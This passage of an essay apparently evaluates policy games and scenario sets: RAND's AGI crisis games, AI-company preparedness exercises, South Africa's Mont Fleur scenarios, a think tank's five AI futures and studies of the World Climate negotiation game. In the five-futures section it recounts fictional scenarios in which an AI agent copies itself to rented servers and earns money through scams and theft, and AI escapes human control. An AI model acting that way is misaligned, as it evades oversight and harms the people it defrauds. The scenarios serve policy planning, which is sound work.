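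The scenarios largely explain why American players worried about China and European players about their own companies. Cyber Surprise features a Chinese AI, while the European exercise features criminals and a national champion. RAND could swap the scenarios to separate the players' outlook from the script. American players would then have to act against a company that Washington had funded, and European players would lose their access to Chinese networks.

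The synthesis on loss of control covers much more than AI systems that escape their developers. It is about what institutions should prepare for a period in which social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might all collapse. Besides Cyber Surprise and Business and Civil Society, it covers a scenario called Remote Control and two about energy, one set in Europe and the other on the Korean peninsula.

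The economic games, which ran from April 2025 to May 2026, included business and civil-society leaders as well as former officials. In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could eliminate whole categories of jobs faster than retraining schemes or unemployment systems could respond. Income tax revenue would shrink just as more people needed public money. Players also feared that a few AI companies could become powerful enough to resist oversight. They saw no easy answer to competition with China, because adopting AI faster could worsen unrest at home, while slowing down could put the United States at an economic and geopolitical disadvantage.

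One of RAND's recommendations is that legislators approve emergency spending powers in advance, to take effect only if job losses pass a set threshold. Even people who doubt that AGI will cause mass unemployment can support this, because they expect that the money would never be spent, though they would still have to agree on the threshold with those who expect to need it.

RAND used an internal AI tool to combine the notes from the economic games, then reviewed the results for accuracy. This kind of synthesis is good at finding worries that many groups share. It may miss an idea that came up only once, and Schelling valued games mainly for such ideas.

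### When everyone advises the same president

In a crisis meeting, players have to ask who can order a shutdown, whether a company's claim is true and how soon the government could act. They have much less reason to discuss whether anyone should build AGI, or how countries might share its benefits, because the president needs advice immediately. Only some groups work backwards from the crisis, which gives them a chance to discuss prevention.

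The crisis format also favours policies for responding to a crisis over policies for preventing one. A committee with a week to act has no time to negotiate a treaty that takes five years, but it will notice that it lacks a stockpile, an emergency power or a back channel. Players may therefore leave thinking that preparedness matters most, even though a treaty might have prevented the crisis. RAND could test this by starting some groups five years earlier in the scenario and seeing whether they still put response plans first.

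The single-government design limits what players can learn about rivals. It does not always make them hostile. In Robot Insurgency, everyone wanted China's help once a common enemy appeared, but the players could only recommend asking for it. Someone playing China could have demanded an end to American restrictions on chip exports before helping, or suspected that the agents were an American weapon. Without that person, players can easily overlook that China might ignore a back channel even if it was set up in advance.

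Domestic opponents of AI are missing in the same way. In RAND's seven Societal Warfare games, which ran from June 2025 to April 2026, China exploited American anger about lost jobs and AI safety, and then attacked AI infrastructure. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on these games (2026) says players found that hostile propaganda works because people already distrust the government and AI companies. No member of the public took part, so the players can only have judged this likely. Some of RAND's recommendations address the grievances themselves, such as retraining for workers and credible safety commitments from AI companies. Even so, union officials and safety campaigners would be useful people to invite, since they might object to a scenario that treats their cause chiefly as a weakness for China to exploit.

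In some other RAND games, people play the rivals. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the game designer Yuna Wong describes a defence planning game in which one player runs the Pentagon and others can play China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The Pentagon player therefore has to allocate resources against "living adversaries".

RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a game that simulates the decisions of national leaders who are bringing AGI into their societies while coping with economic, military and cultural problems. RAND built Tsunami to explore how AGI might affect the way nations behave towards one another, whereas a Day After game mainly shows what one government would want to have.

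Players may fail to cooperate even when a game includes both sides. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers, in which one team represented the United States and another China. Within about an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that an invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. In Intelligence Rising, negotiations late in the game usually failed too. But players in a two-sided game learn that the other side can reject an offer, and they sometimes learn why.

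A team that represents China may not include anyone from China. A game with Chinese and American officials on opposite sides would better test whether a concession that seems generous in Washington also seems generous in Beijing. If the teams swapped countries halfway through, each team would also have to defend the other's position.

### Who played, who paid and what changed

RAND offers the games to policymakers, but many of the players were researchers. The four Robot Insurgency runs had 50 players in total. Seventeen were current or former government officials, seven of them at the top level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One run had one official among its 12 players, and another had only officials. The Societal Warfare games included law students and academics.

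Junior analysts may lack an official's sense of what a department can do, so their games may be a weaker guide to how a government would react. This is less of a problem if the aim is to collect ideas, and Smith and colleagues argue that a wide range of experience is valuable when so much about AGI is uncertain. The European exercises, in which senior officials played ministers, are better evidence of how people in government think.

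Several donors to the programme have a strong interest in AI risk. The funders of the Robot Insurgency study include Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. RAND says that it initiated the research and that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. RAND funded the economic and Societal Warfare reports from its own resources, including unrestricted gifts.

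A sceptic might question the choice of scenario more than the findings. Smith and colleagues say they deliberately emphasised loss of control over AI because people often describe the risk as very large, though they considered it unclear how it might arise. That choice is reasonable for contingency planning, but it isn't evidence that rogue AI is likely.

Girven calls the sessions a growing empirical base for understanding how people reason about AGI. He hopes they will show where experts converge and how the quality of decisions changes as technology speeds up. Notes from the sessions can help identify where experts converge, at least within a single discussion. Measuring changes in decision quality requires a standard for a good decision and runs at different speeds. Smith and colleagues describe a method that relies on notes and observation, without surveying players' beliefs before and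 after. Readers therefore cannot tell from their report whether players who doubted that AI could act on its own changed their minds, or whether opponents moved closer together.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten games about an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants. Players disagreed over whether AI fundamentally changes biological threats or merely adds to them, and over whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Yet their highest priority was better surveillance for outbreaks, which would also help against a natural virus. As in Robot Insurgency, players agreed most easily on a measure that did not require them to settle the argument about AI.

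Three of the researchers behind the games have since co-written *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which aims to turn polarised debates into work on concrete strategies. The games could provide material for this, but RAND designed them to improve preparedness, so it is unfair to call them failures because they didn't reconcile opposing sides.

A fairer test of the games is whether they have improved preparedness. Smith and colleagues do not claim that any agency changed a plan because of Robot Insurgency. They treat their results as a first look at the problem, and propose giving future players the capabilities that earlier players had asked for. This would be useful because if a committee received reliable attribution and still couldn't agree, it would learn that attribution was not enough.

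Resemblance alone would not show that a game led to a decision. If the United States and China opened a back channel for AI emergencies, RAND's players could say they had recommended one, but so could many people who had never attended a session.

### Exercises inside AI companies

In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reports for Axios that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies are also privately working through scenarios of a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely trigger is a large cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expect a major incident within six to 12 months.

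OpenAI confirmed part of this. A spokesperson said that the company's teams discuss a range of scenarios in "preparedness exercises" and that it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. It is unclear whether the exercises have roles, rounds or an umpire, so some may be planning meetings rather than games.

The planners assume that Democrats, strengthened by the midterm elections, would try to shut down AI quickly. Curi reports that the work focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Executives see no chance of regulation passing now, but want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after a catastrophe. Such preparation may produce better laws, since the companies know their systems well. It could also leave legislators in a crisis with only drafts from the industry they are trying to regulate. Players in RAND's economic games described a similar danger.

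Members of Congress have begun to hold their own exercises. On 21 July 2026 CSIS ran one for members of two House committees, in which China was the adversary and a few of the attacks used AI. The organisers asked reporters to leave so that players could speak more candidly. According to Defense One (2026), the lawmakers had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure, and whether moving American forces would deter China or make the crisis worse.

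## Scenario sets as a common language: Mont Fleur and five AI futures

Each group that plays a game ends up with its own story, while a scenario set gives everyone the same few named stories, so people who have never met can refer to them in an argument. The best-known attempt to give political opponents this kind of shared vocabulary took place in South Africa during the negotiations that ended apartheid.

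In February 1990 South Africa's white minority government released Nelson Mandela and legalised the African National Congress (ANC) and other banned organisations. The first election open to all races came in April 1994. In mid-1991 Pieter le Roux, an economist at the University of the Western Cape, was asked to organise another conference on the economy. Instead, he gathered 22 politicians, activists, academics, trade unionists and business people to write stories about what might happen to the country by 2002. They held three workshops between September 1991 and March 1992 at Mont Fleur, a conference centre outside Cape Town, with Adam Kahane, a scenario planner from Shell, as facilitator. The team published its scenarios in 1992, and Kahane later wrote an introduction for a reprint, Global Business Network's *The Mont Fleur Scenarios*.

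### Three questions and four names

The team began with about 30 stories. Members could challenge a story on its facts and logic, but not because they disliked it. A story in which the Chinese army helped to liberate South Africa failed that test. An ANC member proposed one about growth through repression, modelled on Chile, and it led to a discussion that Kahane thinks would have had no place in an ordinary left-wing party debate. The team cut the list to nine stories and then to four, which follow from three questions:

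1. Do the negotiations produce a settlement? If not, the country gets *Ostrich*, in which the government forms an alliance with moderates, the liberation movements resist, and everyone returns to the table in a worse position.
2. Is the transition quick and decisive? If not, it gets *Lame Duck*, in which a coalition hemmed in by vetoes satisfies nobody.
3. Are the new government's policies sustainable? If not, it gets *Icarus*, in which the government spends too freely and the economy collapses. If they are, it gets *Flight of the Flamingos*, with democracy and growth that includes the poor.

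These questions let opponents discuss consequences before agreeing on likelihoods. Many business leaders wanted a long transition with safeguards against radical policies. In the Lame Duck scenario, such a transition keeps investors away for years because they cannot tell what kind of government will follow. Johann Liebenberg of the Chamber of Mines, a member of the team, publicly accepted this point even though business preferred otherwise. Nobody recorded his opinion before the workshops, so he may already have held this view.

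Working with several futures also let the team keep one that seemed unlikely at the time. The team put Ostrich together ten days after white voters had overwhelmingly backed negotiations, when most observers expected an interim government within months. By the time the scenarios appeared, the talks had run into trouble and Ostrich looked much more plausible.

The team published a newspaper insert, made a 30-minute video and presented the scenarios to more than fifty groups, including the leaders of the ANC and the governing National Party. Kahane reports that a preacher urged his congregation towards Flamingos and that a caller to a rural radio station worried about a Lame Duck. F.W. de Klerk, the National Party leader, reportedly responded, "I am not an Ostrich."

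De Klerk's reply is good evidence that the name had reached an opponent, but he used it to reject an accusation, and the reply doesn't show that he changed his position. Each of the four names implies a judgment of its scenario, which made the names easy to remember but awkward for anyone who disagreed with that judgment. A supporter of long power-sharing, for example, would have had trouble defending the policy under the name Lame Duck.

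The published text describes the team as left of centre, even though it included business people. The Inkatha Freedom Party, an important dissenter in the negotiations, had no member on the team, which Kahane considers a failure. He also recommends choosing open-minded participants who are not fundamentalists. Choosing them makes workshops better, but it also means Mont Fleur provides little evidence about whether the method works for people whose views are furthest apart.

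### Did Mont Fleur change economic policy?

Kahane's claims are fairly modest. He writes that the project did not resolve the crisis and that its members did not agree on a solution. They did agree that armed revolution, continued minority rule, a hobbled majority government and socialism would all fail. He thinks this shared understanding, along with many other factors, helped the country reach a settlement.

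Others make the stronger claim that Icarus influenced economic policy. The ANC had promised to reduce poverty quickly through public spending, and the team that warned against overspending included some of the left's most influential economists. After 1994 the new government surprised many people with its fiscal caution. Daily Maverick, a South African news site, names Trevor Manuel and Tito Mboweni among the participants. Manuel later became finance minister and Mboweni governor of the central bank, so the workshops could plausibly have affected government decisions.

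But the ANC's thinking had started to change before Mont Fleur. The historian Bill Freund describes talks in Zambia in the 1980s between the ANC and businessmen, including the chairman of the mining company Anglo American. In 1989, two years before the first workshop, Mboweni and other future ANC policymakers met representatives of the South African finance ministry in Switzerland. Freund also finds a willingness to be moderate in ANC policy documents from before 1990. Mont Fleur may have strengthened a view that Mboweni already held, or given him a vivid way to explain it to colleagues.

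Graham Galer's *Scenarios of change in South Africa* (2004) compares Mont Fleur with two rival corporate projects. From 1986, Anglo American presented a "High Road" and a "Low Road" to between 25,000 and 30,000 people. The financial companies Nedcor and Old Mutual presented their scenarios to more than 45,000 between January 1991 and June 1992. All three sets linked growth to a negotiated political settlement and economic reform, so a politician who came to believe in that link in 1993 could have got the idea from any of them, or from one of the dozens of other forums that met in those years.

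The critics Galer quotes see that similarity as the problem. Patrick Bond complained in 1993 that the organisers and their handpicked participants cared more about reaching a deal than about good analysis. Sampie Terreblanche argued that large companies used scenarios to promote policies that would protect their privileges under democracy. Galer partly agrees, but replies that scenarios can give people with very different views a common language even if the analysis is weak. He is right, but a common language built on weak analysis can also help people agree on a mistake. If the warning about Icarus was exaggerated, poor South Africans missed out on public spending because of the consensus.

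A common vocabulary can also hide disagreement about what the words mean. Anglo American's High Road involved economic growth approaching 10 per cent a year by the mid-1990s. In 1996 Clem Sunter, who had led the project, concluded that South Africa was on the High Road, although its economy was growing at less than half that rate. People who said they wanted the High Road could therefore have been hoping for different things.

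A history of Mont Fleur, commissioned by the United Nations Development Programme and published in 2000, relied mainly on interviews with participants. Its researchers thought one could call the project a "spectacular success", but could also see it as typical of a country that was holding forums of every kind. Although participants are good witnesses to what happened in the room, they can't easily judge what would have happened without the project. Kahane also has a professional interest, since he later co-founded Reos Partners, a consultancy that runs similar projects.

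Historians could learn more from party minutes and speeches. The case for influence would be much stronger if ANC officials began citing Icarus when they rejected spending plans similar to ones they had accepted a few months earlier. Galer left the question open in 2004 and planned to interview people the scenarios might have influenced. By then the South African government had commissioned four new scenarios for the following decade.

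### Experiments with several scenarios

A few experiments have tested whether scenarios change people's judgement. In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), the decision researcher Paul Schoemaker asked business students to give ranges they were confident would contain an uncertain quantity. After working with scenarios, the students gave wider ranges. This is usually an improvement, because people tend to make their ranges too narrow.

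Wider ranges could matter in the AI debate even if nobody's best guess changed. Suppose a sceptic is confident that human-level AI will arrive between 2050 and 2090, and a worried colleague is confident of 2027 to 2032. If scenarios lead them to widen their ranges to 2035–2100 and 2026–2045, both now consider arrival between 2035 and 2045 possible, and they could plan for those years together.

Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are described as a gain or as a loss. In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that management students who went through a scenario exercise were less affected by the wording of a business decision. Such an exercise might also help people who hear about AI mainly as a chance to cure diseases, or mainly as a threat.

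Results with experienced professionals are more mixed. Shardul Phadnis and colleagues (2015) studied transport experts judging long-range investments in freight infrastructure. Using several scenarios did not reliably make these experts less confident, contrary to what advocates of the method often promise. The experts tended to think better or worse of an investment depending on how useful it was in the scenario they had just considered, and after several scenarios they favoured more flexible investments. This supports the worry about games built on one story, such as the AI 2027 exercise, because a single scenario seems to bias people towards whatever works in it. Using a set at least exposes people to scenarios that favour different choices.

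All three experiments measured individuals' judgement. They did not test whether opposed groups moved closer together, so they support only part of what people claim for Mont Fleur.

### Five futures for AI

The AI debate now has scenario sets of its own. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, developed one of them, *The future of AI*, between August 2024 and April 2025. The set sorts futures by whether progress is gradual or fast, and by whether one dominant actor or many competitors develop advanced AI. Each of the five scenarios has two endings. The last column of the table gives the yearly growth in the computing power of the largest training run, before that growth slows.

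| Scenario | What happens | Endings | Initial growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | AI stays useful but limited | A bright winter; Decentralised mayhem | 2.5× |
| Big AI | A few companies control capable AI agents | The agent economy; Silicon blackmail | 3× |
| Diplomacy | An accident prompts governments to cooperate | Licensed utopia; Unstable pause | 3.25× |
| Arms race | The United States and China run secret state projects | Hot war; Multipolar world | 3.25× |
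| Take-off | AI improves itself beyond human understanding | The cognitive revolution; Loss of control | 3.5× |

Computing power grows quickly at first in all five futures, which differ more in how much that growth improves AI. In Plateau, companies run out of good data and larger models bring little improvement, while in Take-off, AI takes over the research and each generation speeds up the next.

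To build the set, the Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors that could change important policy decisions and kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another. They include whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, whether developers know how to give very capable AI the goals they intend, and whether states have signed a binding safety agreement. The team treated each factor as either true or false, which gave 512 combinations. It discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised these with comments from 20 experts.

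This method makes some of the team's choices easy to challenge. The team ruled out an arms race without automated AI research, reasoning that governments would not see slower AI as urgent enough. Ruling out that pairing of two of the nine factors removes up to 128 combinations. Someone who expects gradual progress and fierce rivalry between states, as happened with many earlier weapons, will not find that future in the set. The team also left out futures in which powerful, freely downloadable models cause no large-scale misuse, which it considered plausible but less relevant to policy. A supporter of open models may reasonably object that this excludes the outcome they expect.

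The Centre chose not to say how likely each scenario is, but one of its main conclusions is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". Events have also made Plateau harder to defend, since it has progress levelling off by late 2026 and the AI Futures Project reported fast progress in August. Progress could still stall later, so a slow scenario remains useful, but its dates need updating.

The UK government combined factors in much the same way for its AI scenarios for 2030. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) sorts futures mainly by the pace of progress, from stalling to accelerating. This makes the OECD's scenarios easier to compare with new evidence, but the Centre's second dimension matters for a treaty because it affects how many developers the treaty has to control.

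Mont Fleur differed from all of these in who wrote the stories. Le Roux's team had to agree on every story before publishing it, and its members then defended the stories to their own parties. The Centre's staff wrote theirs and consulted outsiders, including Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project but nobody employed by an AI company. A company executive or a committed sceptic who reads the result has no stake in its terms. An AI version of Mont Fleur would need such people on the team that decides which stories to discard.

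### One treaty at three speeds

A scenario set can still help people examine a policy they disagree about. For example, they could consider how an agreement between states to slow the training of the most advanced AI would fare in a slow case (Plateau), a middle case (Diplomacy) and a fast case (Take-off).

In Plateau, no government proposes a slowdown, because by late 2026 officials no longer expect AI to give anyone a decisive military advantage. In its darker ending, a research group strips the safeguards from an open model in December 2027 and criminals use it for a wave of cyberattacks. The United States, the European Union and China then ban the publication of large models, too late to recall the ones already online. The rest of this paragraph is inference that goes beyond the Centre's story. Many states could sign a treaty limiting training without giving up much, since few companies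 would want larger training runs. States would have years to set up inspections, and one that cheated would gain little. But once the dangerous model was online, a limit on new training could not stop the attacks.

In Diplomacy, an AI agent called Nova copies itself to rented servers in late 2027 and makes about $140,000, mainly through scams and theft. The damage is small, but the incident frightens the public and governments start to cooperate. In February 2029 an American company says it can no longer make its newest model safe to release, and asks the United States and China to ban more advanced ones, including those used only inside companies. The two presidents refuse to stop internal development because neither could check that the other had stopped. They instead ban the public release of more capable models, which is much easier to verify because releases are visible.

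In the ending called Unstable pause, the ban prevents independent safety researchers from studying the most advanced models, because nobody may release them. By mid-2031 AI matches specialised scientists, and both governments start using it for approved research, each afraid of falling behind. In Licensed utopia, researchers first find a way to detect deception by AI, and dozens of countries sign a licensing treaty by late 2031. The technical advance makes the treaty possible, whereas supporters of a pause usually hope that a treaty will give researchers time to make such an advance.

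In Take-off, a company urges the American government in late 2027 to slow down, and the government ignores it. By summer 2028, AI does nearly all the research at the leading American and Chinese developers. In early 2029, the Chinese company publishes two superintelligent models for anyone to download. Before the release, a treaty would mainly have required Washington and Beijing to agree and control their companies, but afterwards it would have to cover everyone with a copy and enough computers to improve it. The point about the treaty is again an inference, since nobody in the story negotiates one.

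The Centre's dates allow a rough calculation of when governments would have to begin, by subtracting the time needed to prepare from a deadline. This assumes a slowdown has to be in force by mid-2031 in Diplomacy, when AI matches specialised scientists, and by mid-2028 in Take-off, when it does nearly all AI research. Scott Alexander estimated that the technology to inspect data centres would take one to two years. In Licensed utopia, about four years pass between the Nova accident and the treaty. The choice of deadlines and the subtraction are additions to the Centre's work.

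| Scenario | Deadline | Latest start if preparation takes two years | Latest start if it takes four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | None | Any time | Any time |
| Diplomacy | Mid-2031 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2027 |
| Take-off | Mid-2028 | Mid-2026 | Mid-2024 |

The dates are fictional, so the table shows only how the answer depends on speed. In Diplomacy, governments can wait for an accident and still have time to set up inspections, unless the work takes four years, in which case it would have to start slightly before the accident. In Take-off, they would have to start while most people still thought the danger was speculative.

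The Arms race scenario describes what happens without trust. In July 2028 China proposes a pause in military AI and links it to its plans for Taiwan. The United States refuses because it cannot verify compliance. One ending is a war. In the other, a nuclear standoff forces both sides to accept a truce first and work out the inspections later, with foreign auditors in data centres and chip factories. Neither side fully believes the auditors, and the truce holds mostly because both fear escalation. A treaty without verification is therefore possible in the Centre's scenarios, but only after a near-catastrophe.

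### Measures for one speed and measures for all

Some measures help whether AI progress is slow or fast. Cyberattacks spread in both Plateau and Take-off, so hospitals and small companies need better defences in either case. In Take-off, terrorists get the material for a virus from a laboratory that makes DNA without screening its orders. Universal screening would help against them and against criminals without AI. Research on verification is also useful across scenarios. It is essential in Diplomacy, must start early to be useful in Take-off, and wastes only a modest sum if progress stalls.

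A limit on AI training is most useful if progress is moderate. Retraining programmes for workers suit slow or moderate progress, because in Take-off AI may be able to do the new job within a year. An early restriction on open models might have prevented the attacks in Plateau, but in Big AI it helps a few American companies gain so much power that they can threaten to cut off Europe. Two people who argue about open models may be worried about different scenarios. If so, the scenario names would help them notice this.

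Measures that work in every scenario may be weak. Suppose DNA screening is worth 10 points whether takeoff is slow or fast, while a crash programme to prepare a treaty costs the same and is worth 0 if takeoff is slow and 100 if it is fast. The treaty programme is the better choice for anyone who puts the chance of a fast takeoff above 10 per cent. In the earlier example, Anna put it at 60 per cent and Ben at 5. Both can support screening, but if the budget covers only one measure, they have to argue again about how likely a fast takeoff is.

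## World Climate: a negotiation game measured before and after play

Players of World Climate, a game about United Nations climate talks, have answered surveys before and after taking part, which the Mont Fleur team did not. John Sterman of MIT's business school developed the game with colleagues at Climate Interactive, an American nonprofit. In *WORLD CLIMATE*, Sterman, Franck and colleagues (2015) argued that many countries could not ratify a binding climate treaty even if diplomats agreed on one, because too few citizens supported cutting emissions. More than 42,000 people in 77 countries played the game between August 2015 and May 2018.

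### How a session works

A session takes one and a half to three hours. The facilitator, playing a senior UN official, divides the players into six delegations: the United States, the European Union, China, India, other developed countries and other developing countries. Each delegation gets a two-page memo on its emissions, public opinion and negotiating goals. After a short talk on climate change, the facilitator asks the players to negotiate an agreement that keeps warming well below 2°C by 2100.

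1. Each delegation decides when its fossil fuel emissions will stop growing, when they will start to fall, and by what percentage a year. It also decides how much to do about forests, and how much money to give to or request from the UN's Green Climate Fund.
2. The delegations bargain face to face. India might offer to cut emissions sooner in return for money, for example.
3. A speaker for each delegation announces its pledge.
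4. The facilitator enters the pledges into C-ROADS, a computer model of the climate. About a second later it displays the expected temperature, sea level and ocean acidity.
5. The players ask why the result differs from what they expected, then negotiate again. There may be a third round before everyone discusses the experience.

Players' first pledges in World Climate always fall short, according to *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018). These pledges often resemble the real ones under the Paris Agreement and lead to about 3.3°C of warming. Many players are puzzled that carbon dioxide in the atmosphere keeps rising even though emissions fall under their agreement.

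The facilitator explains this by comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub. The yearly change in the amount of carbon dioxide equals emissions minus what oceans and plants remove, and emissions are currently about twice as large as removals. Suppose 40 units flow in each year and 20 drain out. Cutting emissions to 30 still adds 10 units a year, and the level stops rising only when emissions fall to 20. (The example keeps removals fixed for simplicity.)

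### What the model settles

When a facilitator decides by judgement that a treaty has failed, as in much of Intelligence Rising, the losing team can blame the facilitator. In World Climate, the facilitator only enters the teams' numbers into the C-ROADS model, which gives the same temperature for the same numbers in every game. C-ROADS closely reproduces climate records since 1850 and the projections of much larger models. Players who distrust it can change its assumptions, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, and run it again. A delegation that expects a mild response can then check whether its pledge would be enough under that assumption.

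This removes one source of suspicion but leaves others. The facilitator still gives the opening talk and sets the target. A player who thinks staying below 2°C would cost too much can obstruct the talks but can't win that argument within the game. The game only covers what each bloc would have to do if the world wanted to stay below 2°C.

C-ROADS also covers only the physical consequences. It calculates the temperature assuming every bloc keeps its pledge, although real governments may miss their targets or cheat. Players can't blame the facilitator for the result, but they could reasonably question whether anyone would carry out the agreement.

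It is uncertain how much the model contributes to what players learn. *Designing for impact* (Kapmeier, Jones and Sterman, 2026) presents the effect of a simulator's rigour and transparency as a hypothesis for future research. One test would be to have the facilitator estimate the warming without a computer in some sessions. If players in those sessions learned as much and trusted the result equally, the negotiation would matter more than the model.

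### What changed between the two surveys

The 2018 study covered 39 sessions in eight countries, with 2,042 players aged 11 to over 75. They took one survey a few minutes to several days before the game and another within a similar period afterwards. Rooney-Varga and colleagues converted the answers to scores from 0 to 1.

The surveys tested whether players knew that people are the main cause of climate change, what its effects are, and how carbon dioxide accumulates. The questions on urgency covered how worried, guilty, angry, alarmed and afraid players felt, and how much the issue mattered to them personally. A separate scale measured hope. The questions on intention covered how likely players were to reduce their own emissions, take political action, and discuss climate change with family, friends or peers.

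All the average scores rose. Understanding of accumulation went from 0.33 to 0.50, urgency from 0.74 to 0.79 and intention to act from 0.81 to 0.85. To compare the changes, the researchers divided each by the typical spread of answers. For urgency this gives 0.05 / 0.13, or about 0.38. By their convention, 0.3 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so the average effects were small.

Among players who started in the lowest third, urgency rose from 0.59 to 0.69, while in the highest third it fell from 0.88 to 0.87. The researchers point out that people near the top of a scale have little room to rise. Part of the pattern may also come from the usual drift of extreme answers towards milder ones, but this drift can't explain the higher average across all players, because the rises and falls would roughly cancel out.

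Players whose sense of urgency and hope rose more also tended to report larger increases in their intention to act. Gains in knowledge were not linked to these increases once the researchers took the other gains into account. This counts against the idea that people fail to act mainly because they lack facts. It also makes a rise in intention poor evidence that a player understands the problem better.

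### Americans who oppose regulation

In the United States, people who oppose government regulation of markets are more likely to doubt climate science. About 160 American players with usable surveys opposed such regulation. The table compares their average scores with those of Americans who favoured it.

| Measure | Favour regulation | Oppose regulation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cause of climate change | 0.86 before, 0.91 after | 0.65 before, 0.82 after | 0.21 before, 0.09 after |
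| How carbon dioxide accumulates | 0.50 before, 0.64 after | 0.30 before, 0.52 after | 0.20 before, 0.12 after |
| Urgency | 0.76 before, 0.80 after | 0.70 before, 0.77 after | 0.06 before, 0.03 after |
| Intention to act | 0.83 before, 0.87 after | 0.79 before, 0.84 after | 0.04 before, 0.03 after |

The gains held for opponents of regulation, and the gap in beliefs about the cause of climate change more than halved. However, most of these opponents already accepted that people cause climate change, and their intention to act was high from the start.

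Rooney-Varga and colleagues report that the two groups no longer differed significantly after the game, which makes the convergence sound more complete than it was. They ran 104 statistical tests and set a very strict threshold, a probability below about 0.0005, to avoid mistaking chance for an effect. This makes their claims of improvement more credible, but it also makes remaining differences easier to miss. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the groups still differed on everything in the table except intention to act.

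*Building Consensus for Ambitious Climate Action Through the World Climate Simulation* (Rooney-Varga, Hensel and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up with 2,080 American players, compared people who favour individual freedom, competition and clear social ranks with people who favour interdependence and equality. The first group began with less knowledge, urgency and intention to act, and gained significantly more on all three. They also moved towards the second group's values.

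The shift in values was modest. In slides with the same title, Rooney-Varga, Rath and colleagues sort 1,101 players by which side of the scale they were on before and after the game. Of these, 109 left the individualist side and 88 joined it, a net change of 21 people, or about 2 per cent. Many of those who crossed may have been near the middle and answered slightly differently the second time. Still, the individualists' average moved significantly and the other group's did not. Chance variation alone would have pulled both groups towards the middle, so the game probably had some effect.

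These studies offer better evidence of shrinking opinion polarisation than anything from the AI games. But both groups moved towards the view the organisers hoped to spread. The researchers also asked how players felt about climate change rather than about their political opponents, so the results don't show whether the two sides came to like or trust each other more.

### Volunteers, missing surveys and no control group

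People who choose to play a climate game are probably more interested in climate change than the general public. But 44 per cent of players in the 2018 study had to take part for a course or programme on another subject, and they gained about as much as the volunteers. They were still mostly students, so the study shows little about older people who avoid the topic.

Missing surveys are a more serious problem. Only 42 per cent of players completed both surveys well enough for the researchers to use them, and in one session just 12 per cent did. Sessions with high and low response rates had similar gains, which is reassuring. But players who completed both surveys started with a stronger intention to act than those who completed only the first, so bored or annoyed players may have dropped out.

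The study also had no control group. Because the surveys were so close together, news is unlikely to explain the gains, but the opening talk might. Players could also have guessed which answers the organisers hoped for, especially when the researchers ran the session themselves. A comparison group that did not negotiate would have helped separate these effects from the effect of negotiating.

Finally, the researchers measured players' stated intentions within days of the game, and people who sincerely intend to become politically active may not follow through.

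### Later studies with En-ROADS

En-ROADS, a newer simulator, models the energy system as well as the climate. Players can try out policies such as a carbon price instead of just entering emissions. In the accompanying role-play, the Climate Action Simulation, delegations represent industries as well as governments.

*Interactive Role-Play with Climate Policy Simulation Can Motivate Evidence-Based Climate Action* (Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,246 participants and found that gains in knowledge and engagement lasted over six months and led to real-world actions. This partly answers the objection about short follow-ups and reliance on intentions. Players' political and social values did not influence the gains, which is encouraging for efforts to reach conservatives. But equal gains do not bring the two sides closer, so the study is better evidence of lasting engagement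 than of falling polarisation.

Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues (2026) studied nearly 1,000 participants in *Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers*. The participants included members of Congress, mayors, diplomats and senior executives, according to Climate Interactive's *New Research* (2026). They left knowing more about climate solutions and more engaged. MIT Sloan reports that a quarter of the people interviewed afterwards said that interacting with others had influenced what they learned and how they planned to act.

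*The Effect of Interactive Climate Policy Simulation with En-ROADS*, a conference abstract, covers almost 1.7 million tweets by 140 policymakers who had used En-ROADS and 447 who had not. Tweets are public acts, so researchers can observe behaviour directly instead of relying on what policymakers say about themselves. However, policymakers who agree to try a climate simulator may already tweet more about the climate. Comparing how each group's tweets changed over time would reduce this problem, but random assignment would deal with it better.

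Some experiments have used control groups, but they tested activities other than a full negotiation. In a German experiment with 271 people, using En-ROADS online appeared to change beliefs about how well particular policies work. *Promoting Pro-environmental Beliefs and Behaviour* compares a choose-your-own-story climate game with a placebo game. British players of the climate game felt more empathy, guilt and anxiety, so a story can stir emotions without bargaining. In a randomised trial at French universities, students who attended a three-hour climate workshop were 7 percentage points more likely than a control group to support costly measures, such as a tax on beef.

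These trials make it more plausible that World Climate causes some of the changes its surveys record. None of them included a negotiation, so they can't show how much of the effect comes from negotiating. The game's makers also have an interest in the results. Climate Interactive's *Peer-Reviewed Research* lists the 2018, 2021, 2025 and 2026 evaluations among its staff's publications, and Sterman co-wrote all four. The 2018 data are public, so sceptics can at least check the calculations.

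### The Mercury Game

*The mercury game* (Stokes and Selin, 2014) describes another treaty game, in which the science is part of the negotiation. The game is based on UN talks about mercury pollution between 2003 and 2009. Over three hours, 11 players representing governments, campaigners, a scientific body and the coal industry debate whether mercury is a global problem that needs a binding treaty. They also decide whether a future agreement should cover emissions to the air, products that contain mercury, and small-scale gold mining.

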